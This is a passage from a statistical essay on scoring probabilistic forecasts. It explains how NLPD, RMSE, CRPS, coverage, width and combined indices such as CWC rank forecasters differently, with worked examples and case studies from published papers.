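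Standardisation can cause the same problem within a single dataset. Many researchers divide outcomes by their standard deviation s before fitting a model. NLPD in the original units is then log s higher than in the standardised units. If s is 12, the difference is 2.5 nats, which is larger than the gap between any two of the example forecasters.

Changing the units of one dataset can reverse two models' ranking by average RMSE across datasets. Suppose model A has an RMSE of 0.10 metres for river heights and 2.2 °C for temperatures, while model B has 0.20 metres and 2.0 °C. B has the better average, 1.10 against 1.15. With heights in centimetres, A has the better average, 6.1 against 11. A change of units can't reverse the ranking by average NLPD, because it adds the same constant to both models' scores. If both models are calibrated and forecast normal distributions with a constant spread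 on each dataset, A's average NLPD is 0.30 nats lower in either unit. The rank averages in ScoringBench avoid the problem for RMSE, because a change of units doesn't alter the order of the models on any one dataset.

### Forecasts given as samples or quantiles

Many forecasters supply a set of simulated values, from which a density must be estimated. Kohonen and Suomela note that NLPD is meaningless if each value is instead treated as a point with a share of the probability. Nearly every continuous outcome would fall between the points and receive an infinite penalty.

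A common remedy is kernel density estimation, which places a small curve on each sample and averages the curves. The evaluator has to choose the width of the curves. With samples of 18, 20 and 23 °C and an outcome of 21 °C, normal curves give these penalties.

| Standard deviation of each curve (°C) | Log penalty (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.91 |
| 0.5 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 2.12 |

Fitting a single normal distribution to the same three values gives 1.88. More samples would reduce these differences in the middle of the distribution, but the tails, where the largest penalties arise, would still contain few samples.

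Bracher and colleagues note that quantiles alone are also not enough to compute the log score, and that approximations run into problems in the tails. Suppose a forecaster's 99% quantile is 24.65 °C and the outcome is 26 °C. The forecaster hasn't specified how the remaining 1% is distributed above 24.65 °C, so the evaluator has to choose. Spreading it evenly over the next 5 °C gives a penalty of 6.2 nats, and spreading it over 20 °C gives 7.6. Spreading it over 1 °C gives an infinite penalty, because the outcome falls outside that range.

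Evaluators often sort outcomes into bins and score the probability forecast for the bin that occurred. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition to forecast monthly deaths in armed conflicts. Teams could submit between 15 and 1,000 samples for each case. The organisers considered kernel density estimates too unstable for the log score, especially because 87% of the country-level outcomes were zero. So they converted each forecast to 1,000 samples, sorted them into 11 bins and added one sample to every bin so that none had zero probability.

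Hegre and colleagues write that the binned score is no longer proper. Fixed bins alone would leave it proper, though not strictly proper, because the score would ignore differences within a bin. The added samples distort it slightly. A forecaster who believes that a bin has a probability of 5% would get the best expected score by stating 4.96%.

The conversion to 1,000 samples can matter much more. Hegre and colleagues give the example of a forecast with samples 0, 0, 0, 2, 11 and 4, and an outcome of 10. None of the six samples is in the bin for 6 to 10 deaths. Repeating them would leave only the one added sample in that bin, for a penalty of 9.98 bits. But the organisers' software interpolates between the samples, which puts many of the new ones in the bin, and the reported penalty is 2.46 bits.

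Other evaluators avoid the log score when they have no density. The VIEWS organisers made CRPS their main metric and the binned log score only a secondary metric. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) explains that the package did not offer the log score for whole-number forecasts because its implementation needed a density.

### Differences that could be due to chance

NLPD is an average over a limited number of cases, and RMSE is the square root of one, so a small difference between two forecasters may not hold on new cases. To judge the difference, one can subtract the forecasters' scores on each case (negative log densities for NLPD, squared errors for RMSE) and compute the standard error of the average difference. If the n cases are independent, this is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n.

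The ideal and wide forecasters show why the pairing matters. Suppose that in 100 independent cases, the mean and spread of each forecaster's scores match their long-run values.

| | NLPD | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.419 | 0.071 | 1.28 to 1.56 |
| Wide | 1.516 | 0.035 | 1.45 to 1.58 |
| Wide minus ideal | 0.097 | 0.035 | 0.03 to 0.17 |

The interval for the difference excludes zero, even though the separate intervals overlap. Someone looking only at the separate intervals might conclude that the forecasters are equally good. Both forecasters make the same errors, so both receive large penalties on the same cases, and subtracting one's scores from the other's removes much of that shared variation. Treating the two averages as independent would give a standard error of 0.079 for the difference, more than twice the correct value.

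Separate intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of a difference, because the standard error of a difference cannot exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors. Deshpande and colleagues use this strict criterion, which is safe but needs more data than a paired comparison. For RMSE, one can pair the squared errors in the same way.

When successive forecasts succeed or fail together, as in the earlier example of the storms, neighbouring differences resemble each other and this standard error is too small. The corrected one is approximately

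√[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + … + 2γ_K)/n],

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart, and K is the longest gap at which they are still related. For forecasts made h steps ahead, K should usually be at least h − 1, because forecasts closer together than h steps can miss the same unexpected event.

Suppose the correlation between the differences is 0.5 one step apart, 0.25 two steps apart, and keeps halving with each further step. The sum is then three times γ₀, so the standard error rises from 0.035 to 0.061. The 95% interval widens to −0.02 to 0.22, and 100 cases are no longer enough to separate the ideal forecaster from the wide one.

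The Diebold-Mariano test applies this idea to score differences. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) uses a version of it for forecasts at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. Bracher and colleagues caution that the test has no widely accepted extension to forecasts for several places at once. A simple option is to average the differences over all places on each date, then apply the formula to the resulting series.

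A standard error can't account for a kind of miss that doesn't occur in the test data. If a forecaster makes a very confident miss once in 1,000 cases on average, there is a 37% chance that a test of 1,000 cases will contain none. Both the NLPD and its standard error will then look too good, much as Kohonen and Suomela's flawless validation results did.

### When RMSE misleads

Squaring gives large errors a disproportionate weight. If a forecaster's errors have a root mean square of 1 in 999 cases and the remaining error is 50, the overall RMSE is 1.87. A rival whose errors are typically 1.5 has a lower RMSE, despite doing worse in almost every case. The forecaster's RMSE would be the same even if the forecast for the difficult case had been a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 50. That case would then add only 5.3 nats to the total over 1,000 cases, so it would have little effect on the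 average NLPD.

Conflict deaths are an extreme case because most months have none and a few have thousands. Hegre's slides compare forecasts that each predict the same number of deaths for every country and month. Mean squared error barely differed between these forecasts and was slightly lower for 20 deaths a month. When Hegre took logarithms first, forecasts close to zero did best.

Even an accurate mean can omit information users need because, as Hegre and colleagues note, situations with very different risks can have the same expected number of deaths. For example, a 60% chance of two deaths and a 1% chance of 120 both have a mean of 1.2. A forecaster who confused the two would have the same expected squared error as one who got them right.

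A series with large values can also determine which forecaster scores better across many series. Suppose two forecasters predict weekly infections in a city that typically has 10,000 and a town that typically has 100.

| Forecaster | Typical error in city | Typical error in town | RMSE over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 50 | 708 |
| B | 1,050 | 10 | 742 |

A has the lower RMSE because of a 5% advantage in the city, although B's errors in the town are only a fifth as large as A's. If both forecast normal distributions with the right spread for each place, B's NLPD is 0.78 nats lower. The city should dominate if the forecasts determine how many vaccine doses to order in total, but not if each place has to plan its own services. For extreme rainfall, *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) argues that accuracy matters equally everywhere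 because each area has built its infrastructure for local conditions. Long forecast horizons can dominate in the same way. Bracher and colleagues recommend looking at each horizon separately, particularly for cumulative counts, where errors build up.

Another remedy is to take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring, so that the score reflects relative errors. Bosse (2024) did this with COVID-19 forecasts for Europe, using distance-based scores such as CRPS, and found that it changed the forecasters' ranking. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so evaluators have to add a constant to counts that can be zero. Hegre and colleagues scored the original counts partly because that constant is arbitrary and would affect most of their cases.

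RMSE can also mislead when the forecaster supplies a median. In the earlier example of waiting times, a symmetric distribution centred on 1 had a lower squared error than the correct exponential forecast, whose median is 0.69. The same is true of an exponential forecast that overstates the mean by 44%, because its median is 1. The correct forecast has a better NLPD than this exponential rival, 1.000 against 1.060. Mean absolute error is the appropriate measure for a median.

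If evaluators stop observing before every event has occurred, squared error may be unusable even for forecasts of the mean. Taggart and colleagues discuss a system that forecasts when a river will reach flood level, up to seven days ahead. If the river hasn't reached that level by then, the evaluator knows only that any flood will come later. Two forecasters could agree about the first seven days but state different mean times because they disagree about the period afterwards, and the evaluator can't tell from the records who is right. Taggart and colleagues prove that no scoring function can properly evaluate forecasts of the mean from such records, but that evaluators can still score quantiles and intervals with adapted measures.

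## How should several metrics be reported and read together?

A good report ranks forecasters by one proper score chosen in advance, and gives RMSE, interval coverage and width alongside it to explain the result. Readers can use these metrics together to tell an overconfident forecaster from one that lacks information, and to see when a simple correction would change the ranking.

### The five forecasters on six measures

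These are the long-run results for the five example forecasters, from the formulas in earlier sections.

| Forecaster | RMSE | NLPD | CRPS | 95% coverage | Mean width | 95% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1.419 | 0.564 | 95.0% | 3.92 | 4.68 |
| Wide | 1 | 1.516 | 0.584 | 99.4% | 5.54 | 5.61 |
| Narrow | 1 | 1.516 | 0.574 | 86.1% | 2.96 | 5.42 |
| Overconfident | 1 | 2.226 | 0.610 | 67.3% | 1.96 | 8.88 |
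| Less accurate | 1.2 | 1.601 | 0.677 | 95.0% | 4.70 | 5.61 |

The overconfident forecaster beats the less accurate one on RMSE and CRPS but loses on NLPD and the interval score. CRPS and the interval score rank the two forecasters differently even though both scores are proper and in the units of the outcome. The 95% interval score depends on the two ends of the interval, and the overconfident forecaster's intervals miss a third of outcomes. CRPS covers every threshold, including those near the centre, where this forecaster's smaller errors help it.

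The wide forecaster and the less accurate forecaster happen to tie on the interval score, at 5.61. Someone who saw only that column couldn't tell that the first needs narrower intervals and the second needs better information.

### What do the patterns indicate?

Dividing the mean width of the 95% intervals by RMSE helps in reading such a table. The ratio is 3.92 for a calibrated forecaster whose errors are normal with a constant spread. The ideal and less accurate forecasters both have that ratio, while the overconfident forecaster's is 1.96, the narrow one's 2.96 and the wide one's 5.54.

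The other is the NLPD gap, which is NLPD minus (1.419 + log RMSE). The part in brackets is the lowest NLPD possible with the same predictive means and one constant normal spread. For normal forecasts with a constant spread, the gap is the spread penalty, so it can't be negative. A negative gap means the forecaster gains from varying its spread or from using a distribution with another shape.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Example |
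|---|---|---|
| Coverage too low, width below 3.92 × RMSE, NLPD gap above zero | Overconfidence | Overconfident, narrow |
| Coverage too high, width above 3.92 × RMSE, NLPD gap above zero | Needless width | Wide |
| Coverage right, NLPD gap near zero, but RMSE and width both larger than a rival's | Missing information | Less accurate |
| Too many outcomes in the 50% intervals and too few in the 95% intervals, or coverage that differs between groups | Spread that fails to track difficulty | One constant spread for easy and hard cases |

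The explanations are only likely ones. A constant bias can look like overconfidence, so it is worth reporting the average error as well.

Lindgren's two fitted models illustrate the NLPD gap. The gap is −0.72 nats for the model that lets its variance change, so varying the spread improved its NLPD. The gap is 0.91 nats for the constant-variance model, because that model's predicted spread was roughly half its typical test error.

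The last pattern in the guide is the easiest to miss. In the earlier example, half the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5 and half have 2. These are the results for a forecaster who always states a standard deviation of 1.458 and one who states the correct one for each outcome.

| Stated spread | RMSE | NLPD | CRPS | 95% coverage | Mean width | 95% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
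| Constant | 1.458 | 1.796 | 0.780 | 92.3% | 5.71 | 8.47 |
| Matched to each case | 1.458 | 1.419 | 0.705 | 95.0% | 4.90 | 5.84 |

The constant-spread forecaster's width is 3.92 times its RMSE and its NLPD gap is zero, so its row looks much like that of a calibrated forecaster with less information. Its coverage at two levels shows that it is miscalibrated, since its 50% intervals contain 66% of outcomes and its 95% intervals contain slightly fewer than 95%. Heavy-tailed outcomes can produce the same pattern, so the next step is to check coverage separately for different kinds of cases.

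Some summaries of adaptivity would miss this fault. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) sorts cases into bins by their stated standard deviation and compares the root mean stated variance in each bin with the RMSE there. If the stated standard deviation never changes, all cases fall in one bin, where both values are 1.458, so the ENCE is zero. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* uses the variation in interval widths, relative to their mean, as a simple proxy for adaptivity. This measure would reveal a constant spread, but it would be the same whether a forecaster stated 0.5 for the easy cases and 2 for the hard ones or the reverse.

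Constant widths also occur in practice. *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) reports that one established method gives its intervals the same width for all 24 hours of a day. Solar power, for example, is certain to be zero at midnight, so intervals of constant width can't be right for it at every hour.

### What changes after correcting the spread?

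Doubling the overconfident forecaster's stated standard deviation, from 0.5 to 1, cuts its NLPD from 2.226 to 1.419, its CRPS from 0.610 to 0.564 and its interval score from 8.88 to 4.68. With this change, the forecaster beats the less accurate one on every score in the table.

NLPD ranks the forecasts as issued, so it gives the relevant ranking for someone who will use them unchanged. In this example, RMSE shows what remains after the spread is corrected, which matters to someone who can rescale the forecasts first.

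The same correction works when the spread varies. Let m be the average of z², where z is the error divided by the stated standard deviation. Multiplying every stated standard deviation by s changes the NLPD of normal forecasts to

½ log(2π) + average of log σᵢ + log s + m/(2s²).

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s² = m. The correction therefore improves NLPD by

½(m − 1 − log m),

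which is the spread penalty with m in place of r. For the overconfident forecaster m is 4, so s is 2 and the gain is 0.807 nats.

When the spread varies, RMSE no longer determines the ranking after the correction. The uneven weather forecaster has a higher RMSE than the steady one (1.458 against 1.300) but a lower NLPD. Both already have m = 1, so rescaling changes nothing and the metrics still disagree. Correcting the spread and ranking again therefore shows whether a disagreement came from the overall size of the stated spread. If it persists, the forecasters differ in where they are accurate, in how well their spread tracks difficulty, or in the shape of their distributions.

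The evaluator must fit the correction on data separate from the test set. If s is set from the test outcomes, m becomes 1 for every forecaster, however poor its uncertainty estimates were. For forecasters with constant spreads, NLPD would then rank them the same way as RMSE.

A spread estimated on separate data will be somewhat wrong, which raises the expected negative log predictive density on new cases. The next table gives the average increase, compared with knowing the right spread, when errors are independent and normal with a constant spread.

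| Past cases used to fit the correction | Average cost on new cases (nats) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.227 |
| 20 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 0.003 |

The wide forecaster's penalty is 0.097 nats, so correcting it from five past cases would make its NLPD worse on average. The correction would help about two times in three, but a few very bad fits would outweigh those gains. With nine or more cases, it would help on average. More flexible corrections, which adjust the whole distribution instead of one factor, generally need more data. For forecasts over time, the evaluator should fit the correction on an earlier period and test it on a later one, as a forecaster would have to.

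### Forecasts of replication studies

In *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) forecast what each laboratory would find when many laboratories repeat a published experiment. They started from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Two of their models forecast the same average effect for every laboratory, and two adjust the forecast for features such as the infants' age. One model in each pair corrects for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish significant results more often.

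They tested the models on 104 results from ManyBabies 1, a project on whether infants prefer the way adults speak to babies. The results already existed, but the first author had not seen them. Effects are in standard deviations.

| Model | RMSE | 95% coverage | Mean width | Forecasts that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect, uncorrected | 0.51 | 100% | 2.71 | 89.4% |
| Adjusted, uncorrected | 0.71 | 88.5% | 2.65 | 87.5% |
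| Average effect, corrected | 0.37 | 99.0% | 2.32 | 52.9% |
| Adjusted, corrected | 0.58 | 95.2% | 2.15 | 76.9% |

The corrected average clearly has the best RMSE, but the corrected and adjusted model is best on coverage and width, with almost exactly the stated coverage and the narrowest intervals. Li and colleagues conclude that no model was best on both point accuracy and interval calibration.

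The other columns help explain this trade-off. The corrected average's intervals are 6.3 times as wide as its RMSE, which indicates that they are wider than necessary. If its errors were roughly normal, a width of about 1.45 would have been enough, much narrower than the adjusted model's intervals. The adjusted model has good coverage even though 77% of its forecasts were too high, because its intervals are wide enough to compensate for the bias.

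However, nobody could have known the right correction in advance. In ManyBabies 4, a project on whether infants prefer characters who help others, the same corrected average had an RMSE of 1.05, and its intervals contained only 84.8% of the 33 results. Narrowing the intervals to suit ManyBabies 1 would have made them worse for ManyBabies 4.

None of the seven metrics that Li and colleagues report is a proper score for the whole distribution or for the intervals, so we can't tell from their tables which model was better overall. The published figures do show how close the two models would be on the interval score. The adjusted model's coverage of 95.2% means five misses out of 104, and the corrected average's 99.0% means one. The adjusted model's intervals are narrower by 0.17 on average, but each unit of distance by which an outcome misses the interval adds 40 to the score, and lower scores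 are better. The corrected average would therefore score better if the adjusted model's five misses together exceeded the corrected average's single miss by more than 0.44, or about 0.09 per miss.

Li and colleagues also simulated 81 scenarios. The adjusted model without the correction for publication bias had the narrowest intervals in 55 of them, but the coverage closest to 95% in only seven. Judged by width alone, this overconfident model would have looked precise. Coverage alone can also mislead. In ManyBabies 4, a different way of building intervals gave the corrected and adjusted model 100% coverage, but the intervals had a mean width of 9.63, and Li and colleagues call them largely uninformative.

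### Forecasts of turbulent flow

*TORNADO* (Mifsut Benet, Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network that forecasts physical systems by drawing several possible next states. The amount of randomness it adds depends on the current state. The paper compares it with three other generative methods on a simulated turbulent flow, with 16 samples per forecast over 20 steps. RMSE below is the square root of the reported mean squared error. The spread ratio is the spread of the samples divided by the error of their mean, so 1 is ideal.

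| Method | RMSE | CRPS | Calibration error | Spread ratio | 95% coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORNADO | 0.346 | 0.145 | 0.039 | 0.765 | 80.0% | 0.624 |
| Flow matching | 0.327 | 0.163 | 0.203 | 0.225 | 28.4% | 0.156 |
| Diffusion model | 0.422 | 0.188 | 0.095 | 0.533 | 63.2% | 0.521 |
| Stochastic interpolant | 0.469 | 0.224 | 0.106 | 1.921 | 99.0% | 2.037 |

Flow matching has the best RMSE, but TORNADO has the best CRPS. Flow matching's coverage explains this difference in ranking, since its 95% intervals contain only 28% of outcomes.

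The diffusion model and the stochastic interpolant have similar calibration errors, but one has too little spread and the other far too much, like the narrow and wide example forecasters. Calibration error doesn't show this difference in direction, and neither does the absolute log of the spread ratio in the paper's main results table (0.628 and 0.653), but width and coverage do.

A method can often improve its calibration by widening its intervals, so Mifsut Benet and colleagues checked whether TORNADO had done so. They found that its intervals are 3.3 times narrower than the stochastic interpolant's and concluded that its advantage does not come from wider intervals. That is true of this comparison, but TORNADO's intervals are wider than those of the other two methods. Both of those methods were overconfident, so the extra width is part of TORNADO's improvement over them.

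TORNADO is still overconfident, with 80% coverage and a spread ratio close to that of the narrow example forecaster. Some of the shortfall in coverage may come from the small number of samples. If an interval can't extend beyond the lowest and highest of 16 samples, even a perfect forecaster's intervals would contain the outcome at most 15/17 (88%) of the time.

RMSE also helps interpret the spread ratio over longer forecasts. After about 20 steps, the errors of all the methods grow quickly, and the stochastic interpolant's ratio moves towards 1. Mifsut Benet and colleagues warn against crediting the interpolant with a better model of uncertainty, because its spread was too large from the start and its errors only later grew closer to it.

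They also sorted locations into three groups by the size of TORNADO's error and divided the stated variance by the mean squared error in each. The ratios were 15.0, 2.0 and 0.34, from the smallest errors to the largest. Even a perfect normal forecaster with a constant spread would have ratios of 16.6, 2.0 and 0.41, because sorting by error puts its luckiest cases in the first group. The ratios therefore don't show that TORNADO's spread is too wide in the first group or too narrow in the last. A test of whether the spread is larger for harder cases should group them by something known in advance.

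### Is it better to report fewer metrics?

With more metrics, researchers have more chances to find one that favours their method. If two methods were equally good and six metrics were independent, there would be a 97% chance that each method scored better on at least one of them. Real metrics are correlated, which lowers that figure, but they can still disagree. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) applied four methods of correcting stated uncertainty to neural networks trained on 16 real datasets. For nearly every dataset and method, at least one metric improved by more than 3% while another worsened by more than 3%. They warn that researchers could select the metrics that make a correction look successful.

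The remedy is to name the primary score before seeing the results, as Patton also advises, and to publish all the other metrics whatever their results. The comparison is then decided by the primary score alone, and the other metrics only help to explain the outcome.

Several metrics often produce no clear winner, which is another complaint about them, but sometimes that is the correct conclusion. In the replication study, a single metric would have hidden a real difference between the models. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of combining ten epidemic models. Its methods improved a weighted interval score, and in several settings coverage, more clearly than they improved RMSE, so RMSE alone would have understated the benefit. The 95% intervals still contained too few outcomes on average,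 which the weighted interval score alone would not have shown.

Metrics can also be redundant. In the table of the five example forecasters, every column can be calculated from the RMSE and the stated standard deviation. Wibbeke and colleagues ranked datasets by each metric and found two clusters of metrics that gave similar rankings. RMSE, width, NLPD, CRPS and the interval score formed one, and several calibration errors formed the other. But they used a single type of model to rank the datasets, and a hard dataset can raise RMSE, width and CRPS together, so the clusters don't show that these metrics would agree about rival forecasters on the same dataset. A sensible way to limit redundancy is to keep one metric for each question: a proper score for overall quality, RMSE for the centre, coverage at two or more levels for calibration, and width for sharpness.

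A single proper score is enough to choose between forecasts if it equals the user's loss and the user will take the forecasts as issued. Messner et al. (2020) hold that no metric is universal, so evaluators should choose one that reflects the forecast user's costs. But published comparisons serve many users with different costs, and a forecaster who wants to improve needs to know what went wrong, which the score alone doesn't reveal. For example, the wide and narrow forecasters have the same NLPD but need opposite corrections.

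Each important difference in a metric needs its own uncertainty estimate, calculated from paired scores as described earlier. Comparing the overconfident forecaster with the less accurate one on 100 independent cases would typically give the following results.

| Overconfident minus less accurate | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | −0.44 | 0.15 | −0.73 to −0.15 |
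| NLPD | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.16 to 1.09 |

Neither interval includes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either difference. If one had included zero, there would be a difference on one metric and an unclear result on the other, which is a much weaker finding than a reversal.

### Should calibration errors replace proper scores?

Wibbeke and colleagues go further and recommend ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) as the most dependable metrics, partly because most proper scores failed to detect faults that the team had deliberately introduced in its tests. Two features of these tests weaken this conclusion.

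The 3% threshold for counting a metric as changed can hide an error in the spread that ENCE detects. In one test, every stated standard deviation was multiplied by 0.9. For the ideal forecaster, this would raise NLPD by 0.8%, CRPS by 0.3% and the interval score by 2.2%, all below the threshold, while ENCE would rise from zero to 0.11. Proper scores change little near their minimum because a small error in the spread makes the forecast only slightly worse. A percentage change in NLPD also has no clear meaning, since a change of units can make NLPD zero or negative.

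The other is how they simulated predictions. They drew each prediction from a normal distribution with mean y, the true outcome, and standard deviation σ, then multiplied it by 0.9 to create a bias. This changes the expected squared error from σ² to 0.81σ² + 0.01y², which is lower whenever y is within 4.4σ of zero. They say that most proper scores wrongly favour the altered predictions, but in many cases those predictions may really have been better.

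### Why not combine coverage and width in one index?

CWC is the best-known attempt to reduce coverage and width to one number. Khosravi and colleagues proposed it around 2010, and *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) still uses it as its main metric. In the version that Wibbeke and colleagues describe, W is the mean width divided by the range of the outcomes, c is the measured coverage and c* is the stated coverage. Then

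CWC = W if c is at least c*,

CWC = W · [1 + exp(η(c* − c))] if c is below c*,

where η is usually 50 and lower values are better.

The index jumps when coverage falls below the stated level. Without the division by the range, which is the same for every forecaster, the ideal forecaster's CWC is 3.92. If its intervals were 0.4% narrower, coverage would be 94.9% and CWC would be 8.0. The less accurate forecaster scores 4.70 and the wide one 5.54, but the narrow one scores about 260 and the overconfident one about 2 million. Chance alone can trigger the penalty. In a test of 100 independent cases, the ideal forecaster has a 38% chance of coverage below 95%, which would multiply its score by at least 2.6.

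CWC can also reward dishonest forecasts. Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, prove this with outcomes between 0 and 1 that have density 12(x − ½)², so most fall near the two ends. The correct central 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983 and has a CWC of 0.966. A forecaster could instead give the whole range from 0 to 1 on a random 90% of occasions and the single value 0.5 on the rest. Coverage is still 90%, but the average width falls to 0.9, so these uninformative intervals get the better CWC. The interval score ranks them correctly, at 0.98 for the honest intervals and 1.65 for the others.

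The trick also works without randomness. The earlier forecaster, which matches its spread to the easy and hard cases, could widen its intervals for the easy cases until they cover 98.4% and narrow those for the hard cases until they cover 91.6%. Overall coverage would stay at 95%, and the mean width would fall from 4.90 to 4.66. CWC would improve, although the intervals for the hard cases would now be too narrow. The interval score would worsen from 5.84 to 6.07.

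The flaw comes from measuring coverage over the whole test set. A forecaster can cover some cases too rarely and make up the coverage in others, where doing so adds less width. The interval score avoids this because it scores each case separately before averaging, and in each case the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the interval that matches their beliefs.

Other combined indices have related problems. *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* uses a version of CWC that penalises too much coverage as well as too little. Higher values are better, and the index equals one minus the normalised width when coverage is exactly right. Pinson and Tastu's random intervals would therefore still score higher, at 0.1 against 0.034.

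In *Accurate and Reliable Forecasting using Stochastic Differential Equations*, Cui, Deng and colleagues (2021) multiply a calibration error by the forecast's squared error relative to that of always predicting the average. They intend the product to reflect both calibration and sharpness, but it doesn't include interval width. Because the product is zero whenever the calibration error is zero, the climatological forecaster from the earlier example would get a perfect score and beat the wide forecaster, despite its worse RMSE and NLPD.

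Adding terms instead of multiplying them doesn't solve the problem if the weights are arbitrary. Lin, Handley and Sadek (2016), in *Interval Prediction of Short-Term Traffic Volume Based on Extreme Learning Machine*, add a coverage error to a term of the form

w₁ · α · width + w₂ · (distance of the outcome from the interval).

This term would be proportional to the interval score if w₁ were half of w₂. For 90% intervals (α = 0.1), they instead chose w₁ = 6 and w₂ = 0.1. Narrowing an interval by one unit then lowers the width part of the term by 0.6 and raises the penalty for a miss by at most 0.1. Before they rescale it, the term is therefore always lowest when the interval has zero width, and only the separate coverage error discourages such an interval.
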